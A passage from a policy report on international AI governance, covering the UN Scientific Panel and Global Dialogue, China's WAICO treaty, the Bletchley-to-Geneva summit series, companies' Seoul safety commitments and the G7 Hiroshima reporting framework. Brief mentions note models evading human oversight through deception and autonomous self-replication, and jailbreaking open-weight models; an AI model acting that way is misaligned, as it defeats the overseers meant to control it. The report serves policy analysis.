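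The members wrote the UN's first assessment in about a month and a half, using figures through May. It has 386 references, mostly to academic papers, public reports and material from companies. Its central argument is that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete, because waiting until then may be too late. To support this, it cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads and which grew out of the Bletchley summit, one of the UN's supposed rivals.

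A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the report was valuable mainly because experts from different countries had agreed so quickly. That seems right. Specialists will find little new in the report, but a government that distrusts an assessment from London or San Francisco may accept similar findings from a group that the General Assembly appointed.

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

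Governments had five days to study the report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It covers seven themes, from safe and trustworthy AI to open-source models. The programme gave the Panel one hour on the first morning to present its findings. Ministers then began a session on "harnessing the benefits of AI for all".

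More than 3,000 people took part in the meeting, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts the number of participants at over 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

The main output was a summary by the co-chairs. CADE reported that its recurring themes included capacity, human rights and international cooperation. Under the resolution, the co-chairs draft the summary themselves, so it commits no government to anything. Before the meeting, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador had said the process would aim for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The Global Network Initiative reported that Tammsaar, her Estonian co-chair, treated the summary and the follow-up as the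 third phase of the process. A summary alone is a thin result, though this was only the first meeting.

In February, the United States had objected to both the Panel and the Dialogue, while China had supported both but stressed capacity building. Aneja and Gupta later placed the United States outside the Dialogue or on its edges. Neither government used its statement to ask the UN to take up limits on frontier models, so the Dialogue had little chance of producing any.

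The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a new annual report from the Panel will inform it. The UN General Assembly instructed the co-chairs of that Dialogue to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This will be the first time the process requires governments to agree on anything of substance, though agreeing on priorities is still several steps short of agreeing on a rule.

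Those understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could not close the bodies alone, but it could decline to take part or contribute money.

### Does spreading AI strengthen the companies that build it?

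The Panel warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The Panel linked this concentration to higher prices for other firms, weaker democratic accountability and the power to coerce countries by cutting off their access.

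Critics can use these findings to argue against the UN's own programme. The Assembly wants the Dialogue to help developing countries gain access to AI applications. If a health ministry rebuilds its clinics around a foreign company's model, the company gains a customer that will find it harder to leave. Some of the measures the Panel suggests, such as cheaper access to companies' models and credits for computing power, are close to discounts on the suppliers' products. The Panel's members themselves note that wider access to computing power would open new markets for suppliers.

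The Panel says that access alone is not enough, because the AI divide is also about countries' capacity to influence how AI develops. It suggests that local data centres, trained staff and testing institutes could help to narrow the divide. It also suggests that groups of countries pool money, data and energy, perhaps with help from a global fund that Guterres has proposed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, similarly warned in a UN press release that AI could leave communities dependent on systems "built without them in mind".

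This answers part of the objection. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can switch the model off. But it must still buy advanced chips, and the Panel reports that a single company has at least 80% of the market for designing them. Testing institutes are a better investment from this point of view because they make a country a more demanding customer without tying it to any supplier. They are also useful for safety. The balance between these kinds of help will depend partly on the capacity-building proposals that Guterres promised at the launch (United Nations, 2026).

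### The two bodies and the six tasks

The Panel performs the first of the six tasks, assessing evidence, and neither body now performs any of the other five. Of those five, the Dialogue comes closest to performing the second, agreeing on limits, but it has no procedure for adopting them. Governments could use the New York consultations to name the testing of dangerous models as a priority, and negotiators elsewhere could build on that.

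The Panel's mandate covers only existing research, not testing models. For incident reporting, it points to databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to reporting duties that EU law will impose on some companies. Such databases help researchers learn from past failures, but they would be of little use to a government that needs a warning within hours. The Global Dialogue cannot send such a warning either, because it meets for only two days a year. There are no limits yet with which the UN could verify compliance, and neither body could punish a violation or withhold chips.

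A shared assessment of the evidence still has value, because governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to agree on what to do about it. The Panel is well suited to producing one if it can keep up with the technology. An annual report will often be out of date, as Ressa acknowledged when she said that figures from May already felt old by July. The thematic briefs could be more current, since the Panel can issue them whenever it sees the need. Its provisional list of subjects for them includes the environment, child safety, financial markets and the use of AI in space, but so far not loss of control or biological misuse.

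## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China took less than a year to turn WAICO from a proposal into a signed treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and President Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, that November. By June 2026, Beijing was speeding up preparations and inviting everyone to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the city's annual AI conference opened.

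Many of the governments at that conference did not sign. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended. Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand is not among the known members.

Eight more states signed two weeks later. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the rest had their diplomats in Beijing sign. China's Foreign Ministry now refers to 38 founding members, one more than the total from these two rounds, and it is not clear which state is the 38th.

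### Who has joined

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists 37 members by region and counts Russia as part of Asia. The table puts the most populous countries first in each group.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
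| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Chatham House described all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, which stretches the term to cover Russia, Belarus and Serbia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. That seems high, since they have roughly 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's total. About 1.4 billion of those people live in China.

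China is the only member whose companies build frontier AI. Several others can contribute resources, such as Malaysia's data centres or Russia's software engineers, but SESEC considers most members' technological capabilities limited. The United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Israel all have notable AI developers or laboratories, but none has joined, nor has any other EU state. India and the United Arab Emirates are also absent, although both belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. India's absence is awkward because the organisation claims to answer the call of the Global South, and India is the most populous developing country.

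The members seem to have joined mostly for practical reasons. Cambodia's prime minister used his speech in Shanghai to ask for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary of the speeches published by Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, suggested another motive in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She wrote that China might look like the more predictable supplier because American policy on foreign access to frontier models has changed quickly and confusingly.

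### What the agreement provides

Digital Watch hosts a public copy of the agreement, which puts WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage members to develop open-source software and models together. The third is to support the UN, partly by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact.

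The organisation's two organs are a Council of the members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and it can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The Council can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, so China has no veto. If all 38 members voted, any 13 of them could block a decision.

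The budget is much less clear. Blablová wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. The Foreign Ministry's announcement of the signing does not mention money. Who pays matters because a Secretariat that depends on one government for most of its income will find it hard to displease that government, whatever the voting rule.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the organization's objectives, alongside increasing access to AI. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, a Russian regional news report, gives the same aims. Neither summary mentions a duty to test models or report incidents.

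The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect, and two are known. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that the Russian government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date is probably the decree's. A third ratification should not be hard to find among the 38 founders.

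WAICO was not yet running in November. Soon after the signing, SESEC wrote that the organisation was still settling its leadership. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 9 November that China would push to get WAICO operating, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, but he did not mention safety work.

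### Why China built outside its "main channel"

Beijing says WAICO complements the UN, although founding a separate organisation seems to contradict China's description of the UN as the main channel for AI governance. By Beijing's account, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of its three priorities is to help the UN play a better role. Xi says it answers a demand from developing countries. On this view, governments would keep negotiating global agreements in New York and Geneva, while WAICO would help poorer countries gain the means to use AI and take part in those talks.

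The explanation works fairly well for capacity building, although the UN is active there too. According to Caixin Global, Guterres told the Shanghai conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a capacity-building network started by the UN, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. WAICO could duplicate both. But the General Assembly gave the UN no new money for this work when it adopted China's resolution in 2024, so Beijing can reasonably say that a separate organisation might deliver more.

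China's 2023 Initiative called for talks within the UN on an international AI institution, but WAICO is outside the UN, which weakens the explanation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. WAICO keeps the Initiative's themes of sovereignty and equal access, but not its choice of venue.

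Guterres also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He welcomed WAICO and attended its signing, but his argument that every nation needs a seat supports the UN at least as much as a body with 38 members. According to Caixin Global, he also called for mutually recognised governance standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. This is more specific about safety than WAICO's three priorities.

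China may have found it easier to build its own organisation. Inside the UN, it would have had to negotiate with 192 other governments, including the United States, which voted against appointing a panel of scientists. The Panel's first report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. Outside the UN, Beijing could draft the treaty with willing partners and choose the headquarters. This comparison makes WAICO look slightly better than it should, because the Panel has published a report while WAICO has only gathered signatures.

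### Beijing's club?

Critics see WAICO as a Chinese-led club that uses the UN's vocabulary. *Waico*, an opinion piece in Singapore's Business Times, calls it a "club" and argues that it can shape how the world uses AI without any official authority. Even CGTN, China's state broadcaster, raised the question of a club in the headline *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026).

Writing for CEIAS, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, made the most detailed case that Beijing is building parallel institutions under its own leadership to make its approach to AI seem normal. That approach centres on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may control its own digital space, which in Caster's view excuses governments from human-rights law. WAICO can help normalise this approach without replacing existing bodies. It can train officials,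 set technical standards and build networks, and its members can then promote Chinese positions in more influential bodies. Caster also noted that within the UN, China prefers processes that states control to those, like the Internet Governance Forum, in which companies and campaigners have a larger part.

Caster's evidence comes mostly from Chinese policy papers and speeches, understandably, since the organisation was only three weeks old. The treaty's rules fit his account less well, because any state can apply and the other members could outvote China. But Beijing hosts the organisation, serves as the treaty's depositary and is the only member with frontier models to offer. A government that hopes for training places and cheap access to AI is unlikely to organise a majority against the country providing them. "Club" therefore describes the likely balance of power in WAICO better than it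 describes the treaty.

Blablová doubts that official documents will be the main route for Chinese influence. She describes WAICO as mostly a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Norms might spread instead through the infrastructure and models that members adopt. If a ministry builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model, it may inherit the developer's safety settings and test methods without anyone negotiating a standard. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, questions in the same collection whether the companies supplying the models can afford to do so. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, so Chinese laboratories may win users around the world but not earn enough to keep competing.

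Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment expects Beijing to use WAICO to prepare common positions for the UN. Caster describes much the same mechanism, and they differ mainly on whether those positions would be worth promoting. WAICO's members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, too few to carry a contested vote. But a group that arrives with an agreed text can still greatly influence a meeting that must produce "common understandings", as the second Global Dialogue must in New York in May 2027. WAICO would have little time to prepare. Its members could probably agree quickly on capacity building and against export controls. It is harder to see what would unite them on dangerous models, which almost none of them build.

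### What WAICO could do about catastrophic risk

Xi has said more about dangerous AI than WAICO's priorities suggest. In Shanghai he called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems, and for AI to stay under human control. Chatham House interprets this as opposition to systems that train themselves and escape human control, but adds that in China "human control" in effect means control by Communist Party bodies. A party regulator with the power to shut down a data centre would provide some protection against a runaway system, but could also use that power to censor.

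The programmes Xi announced have little to do with either problem. Caixin Global lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. Split evenly among the 130 or so states of the Group of 77, the training comes to about 38 places per country. Neither Caixin Global nor Chatham House mentions courses on testing models or handling incidents. The promises are also China's rather than WAICO's. Chatham House expects the training to run through centres in other groups China belongs to, so it could go ahead even if WAICO never opened.

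One of WAICO's priorities, encouraging members to develop open-source AI together, could add to the danger. It helps countries that cannot afford American models, but it also spreads systems whose safeguards users can remove. Blablová points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing of these models.

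Writing a common test for open-weight models is probably the most useful thing WAICO could do, and the treaty seems to allow it. The Council could set up a working group to write the test. Members could then bar models that had not passed from public services, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part. For biological and cyber misuse, the evaluators would have to examine what a model can do without its safeguards, since an attacker would remove them first. They would also have to finish before release, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Only Beijing could make Chinese companies wait for the result, and it could do so under its own law without WAICO.

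WAICO could also train the investigators and emergency teams that members would need if a model ran out of control on their servers. It has no comparable way to reach American models. The Council could invite the United States as an observer, but Washington is unlikely to accept a non-voting seat in Shanghai when it can talk to Beijing directly.

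## The case for summits of willing states

The United States has stayed out of WAICO and taken little part in the UN's Dialogue, so neither body is assured the participation of both countries that build most frontier AI. A host can convene a summit without the consent of all 193 UN member states. Supporters of the AI summits would begin with the governments and companies that can do something about dangerous models, and let others join later.

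Supporters expect a small group to agree sooner than a universal one, and on something more specific. The host can invite companies as well as governments, since the companies have the models and know the most about how those models behave. The host can also limit the discussion to frontier risk, whereas the UN's Dialogue must cover seven themes in two days. Once the first group has agreed on a text, other states and companies can sign it.

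The case for summits of willing states assumes that a few countries and companies control most of the danger. In his essay *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím, a former Venezuelan trade minister, advised governments to find the smallest group of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. For frontier AI that group could be very small. The assumption is weaker for open-weight models, since their developers cannot control who runs them.

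### Bletchley and the invitation to China

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. It aimed to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. A UK government (2023) press release described the guests as "leading AI nations", although the 28 included countries from Africa and the Middle East.

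The Bletchley Declaration addresses catastrophic risk more plainly than the other three summit texts. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, but set no limit on any model. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording "maybe B+", noting that it did not mention an AI takeover. The same reader was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that had signed, and hoped for stronger agreements "with teeth" later.

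Bletchley's other results were more practical. A minister told the UK Parliament that these included the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The government had also pressed leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. However, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute this access by late April 2024.

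Some in Sunak's own party opposed his decision to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Declaration, but it was not in the smaller group of governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing models before release. Sunak therefore got China to sign a description of the danger while keeping its officials away from the models, which was the more sensitive matter.

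### Seoul

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit on 21–22 May 2024, less than seven months after the first. The leaders' meeting on the first day was essentially the G7 with three other countries. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) lists the seven G7 members plus Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU.

China took part in person on the second day, when ministers met, but signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. The ministers went further on loss of control than the Bletchley summit had. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability "to evade human oversight", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Their examples were manipulation, deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model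 copies itself to new machines and adjusts to them without human help.

TVC News reported that governments and companies also agreed that the next summit, in Paris, would define "red lines", or levels of risk that would require international countermeasures. Defining them would have been difficult, but it would have been a real step towards agreeing limits, the second of the six tasks.

### Paris and New Delhi

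France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave innovation and the economy a larger part. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* reproduces the text, which defines no red lines and has one short paragraph on safety. In that paragraph, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information.

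RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, claims that the organisers "excised" discussion of risk. Participating organisations had to present emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and Bengio's report was discussed in a back room. Meanwhile, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund. "Excised" is a little strong, since the summit's statement does mention safety, but the statement gives no indication that the series began with a warning of catastrophe.

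Britain and the United States both refused to sign, for different reasons. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A stronger passage on dangerous models might have persuaded Britain, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States, which had become hostile to global governance of AI under President Trump. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

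The New Delhi summit was much larger. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries at the meeting of 16–20 February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the declaration as of 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration.

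*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists seven "pillars" in the New Delhi Declaration, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and secure systems. Governments described security chiefly as a way to build trust and gain more from AI. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) similarly described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

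| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | China | United States | What the text offers on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Warns of catastrophic harm from misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; a larger group for the ministers' statement | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Ministers warn of severe risks, including models that evade oversight |
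| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | Signed | Refused | Notes earlier commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Endorsed | Endorsed | General support for secure and trustworthy AI |

China signed three of the four main texts, more than its complaints about exclusive groups would suggest. It did not sign the one from Seoul, where the leaders' meeting came closest to the kind of group Beijing objects to. But the only text with strong language on catastrophe that both China and the United States signed dates from 2023. By 2026 the two governments could still sign the same text, but it required almost nothing of them.

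### What the companies promised at Seoul

The best evidence for the summits is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers agreed to on the first day in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu and an institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, and the 20 signatories include two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

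*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main promises. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them;
- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
- refrain from developing or deploying the model "at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

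The companies also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit. No UN body has obtained anything comparable. Developers made specific commitments on catastrophic risk six and a half months after governments first met, while the UN took much longer to produce its first scientific report. Chinese companies signed even though their government did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

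Bengio welcomed the commitments as an important step towards an international regime, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments*. Their second promise is weak because each company sets its own thresholds and can comply by choosing ones it does not expect to reach. Red lines from the Paris summit could have given all the companies a common standard, but governments never set any.

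### Did the companies keep their word?

By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Fewer may have met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such policies before Seoul, so the commitments led to nine frameworks at most, which is still a considerable effect for a promise with no penalty.

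*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and gave them low scores. Its 65 weighted criteria were adapted from standards in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process. The researchers allowed that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their more serious complaint was that the language was often so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitment.

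An assessment of this kind shows what a company has written, and the company may behave better or worse than that. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it is often unclear whether developers follow their own frameworks, and proposed that outside reviewers check. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission such reviews, but the Seoul text does not require them. It asks companies only to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking that they follow their frameworks, so the public cannot tell whether most signatories comply.

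The promise to stop has also proved fragile. Anthropic had gone further than most companies by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, three days after the New Delhi Declaration, a new version of its policy took effect without that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

 

The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic could answer that it had not reached a threshold. A joint promise should have made stopping easier, because each company could expect the others to stop too, but the change suggests that Anthropic did not expect the others to stop.

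The frameworks may matter more as a basis for law. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements. If so, the summit's achievement was getting companies to write down practices that national authorities could later make compulsory, which is close to what Bengio asked for.

### Why the agenda changed

The summit texts covered catastrophe less as more countries signed them. The choice of host seems to explain at least as much of this change as wider attendance, which critics blame. The timing only partly fits the critics' explanation, because the Seoul leaders, the smallest group of all, had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals of the series. At Paris, the French government, which had its own AI industry to promote, changed the programme. The American position had also changed between Seoul and Paris.

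India's organisers answered the critics by arguing that all of humanity must share the benefits of AI, and took "Welfare for all, Happiness for all" as their guiding principle. Fortune reported that many participants hoped the summit would help middle powers shape the technology, so that its gains did not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. As at the UN, attention to development may also win support for safety rules.

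This is a good reason to invite more countries and to talk about development, but it does not explain why the red lines disappeared. Poorer countries also have an interest in safety, and they have fewer means of protecting themselves. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

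The summit series has no secretariat, treaty or means of enforcement. It had no permanent staff to remind France of the task it inherited from the Seoul summit, or to ask the eight missing companies for their frameworks. Each host starts with its own priorities, and a government that dislikes them can only stay away or refuse to sign.

### Smaller groups and the Geneva summit

In autumn 2026, some governments returned to working in smaller groups and focusing on frontier risk. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September with 22 endorsements. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By late November, 32 states and the European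 Commission supported the call. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

Macron then gathered about 50 participants, many by video, on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories cite the Seoul commitments and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the evaluations will cover cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Developers agreed to give qualified outside experts access and to build ways to shut their models down. Governments and companies also promised to strengthen early warning of serious incidents.

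This supports the claim that a small group can stay focused on frontier risk, but the group lacked important members. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed at first. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, which had both signed at Seoul. The United States and China did not sign either, although Bessent joined the discussion. Seventeen states had endorsed the text by late November. It sets no shared risk limits, so governments had still not finished the job they set themselves in Seoul two and a half years earlier. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

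Even UN Secretary-General António Guterres has adopted the format. He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, arranged a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for about 150 participants, with no plan to negotiate a text.

The next summit in the main series will be in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it in 2028. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss government's two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government also wants "stable and effective processes" for international discussion, which might repair some of the damage from changing hosts. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)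 puts the federal budget at nearly six million francs.

Swiss members of parliament from all six political groups have asked their government to put extreme risks at the centre of the Geneva AI summit and to aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now recommends accepting their motion.

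Andrey would like Geneva to do for AI what Basel does for banking. The Basel Committee began in the 1970s as a small group of bank supervisors from rich countries and later admitted others, including China. Its standards have no legal force, but members apply them through national law, and a permanent secretariat supports the work between meetings. Supporters hope the summits will grow in a similar way. Basel's members already had authority over their own banks when they began to agree on common rules, and Geneva's members would need comparable authority over AI.

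## The G7 process and the network of safety institutes

The AI summits have no permanent staff to ask companies whether they have kept their promises. The G7 partly fills that gap through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, whose staff collect and publish reports from AI developers. Nine countries and the EU have also linked their safety institutes in a network, where technical staff compare ways of testing models. Supporters of building on these arrangements argue that engineers can agree on how to test a model more easily than diplomats can agree on what its developer may do.

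### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that October issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include looking for risks before and after release, protecting models against theft and sharing information about incidents. The OECD piloted a questionnaire on these actions in mid-2024, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*, and opened it to all organisations in February 2025.

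The questions cover risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Organisations describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. It does not certify them, and no other body is responsible for checking them. A company can therefore meet all the framework's requirements by reporting honestly that its safeguards are weak.

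Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that initially promised to report under the framework. Seven are Japanese, none is Chinese, and the others include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, and the first round produced 25 in total, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. By October 2026, 31 organisations had answered a revised version of the framework, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

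That is slow growth, given that 56 more companies joined the Hiroshima process in May 2026. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune sur les enjeux* cites Le Monde for that figure and lists Google, OpenAI and Amazon among the new signatories, although all three had promised more than a year earlier to report. At least 25 of the 56 had no published report under the revised framework by October.

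The OECD reviewed the first round in September 2025 and found that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Many were using increasingly sophisticated evaluation methods, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). But the OECD was reviewing what organisations chose to report about themselves, and some respondents were advisory firms and educational institutions that build no frontier models. Stelling and colleagues, who scored companies' safety frameworks, gave a much less favourable assessment.

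The questionnaire could still be useful to regulators, because a government could require companies to answer the same questions and penalise false answers. Companies would have little ground to complain that the format was new to them.

### What the G7 has said about frontier risk

The G7 said little about catastrophic risk in 2025, when Canada held the presidency. In June its leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity", and its ministers followed in December with the *Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which is about helping small firms use AI.

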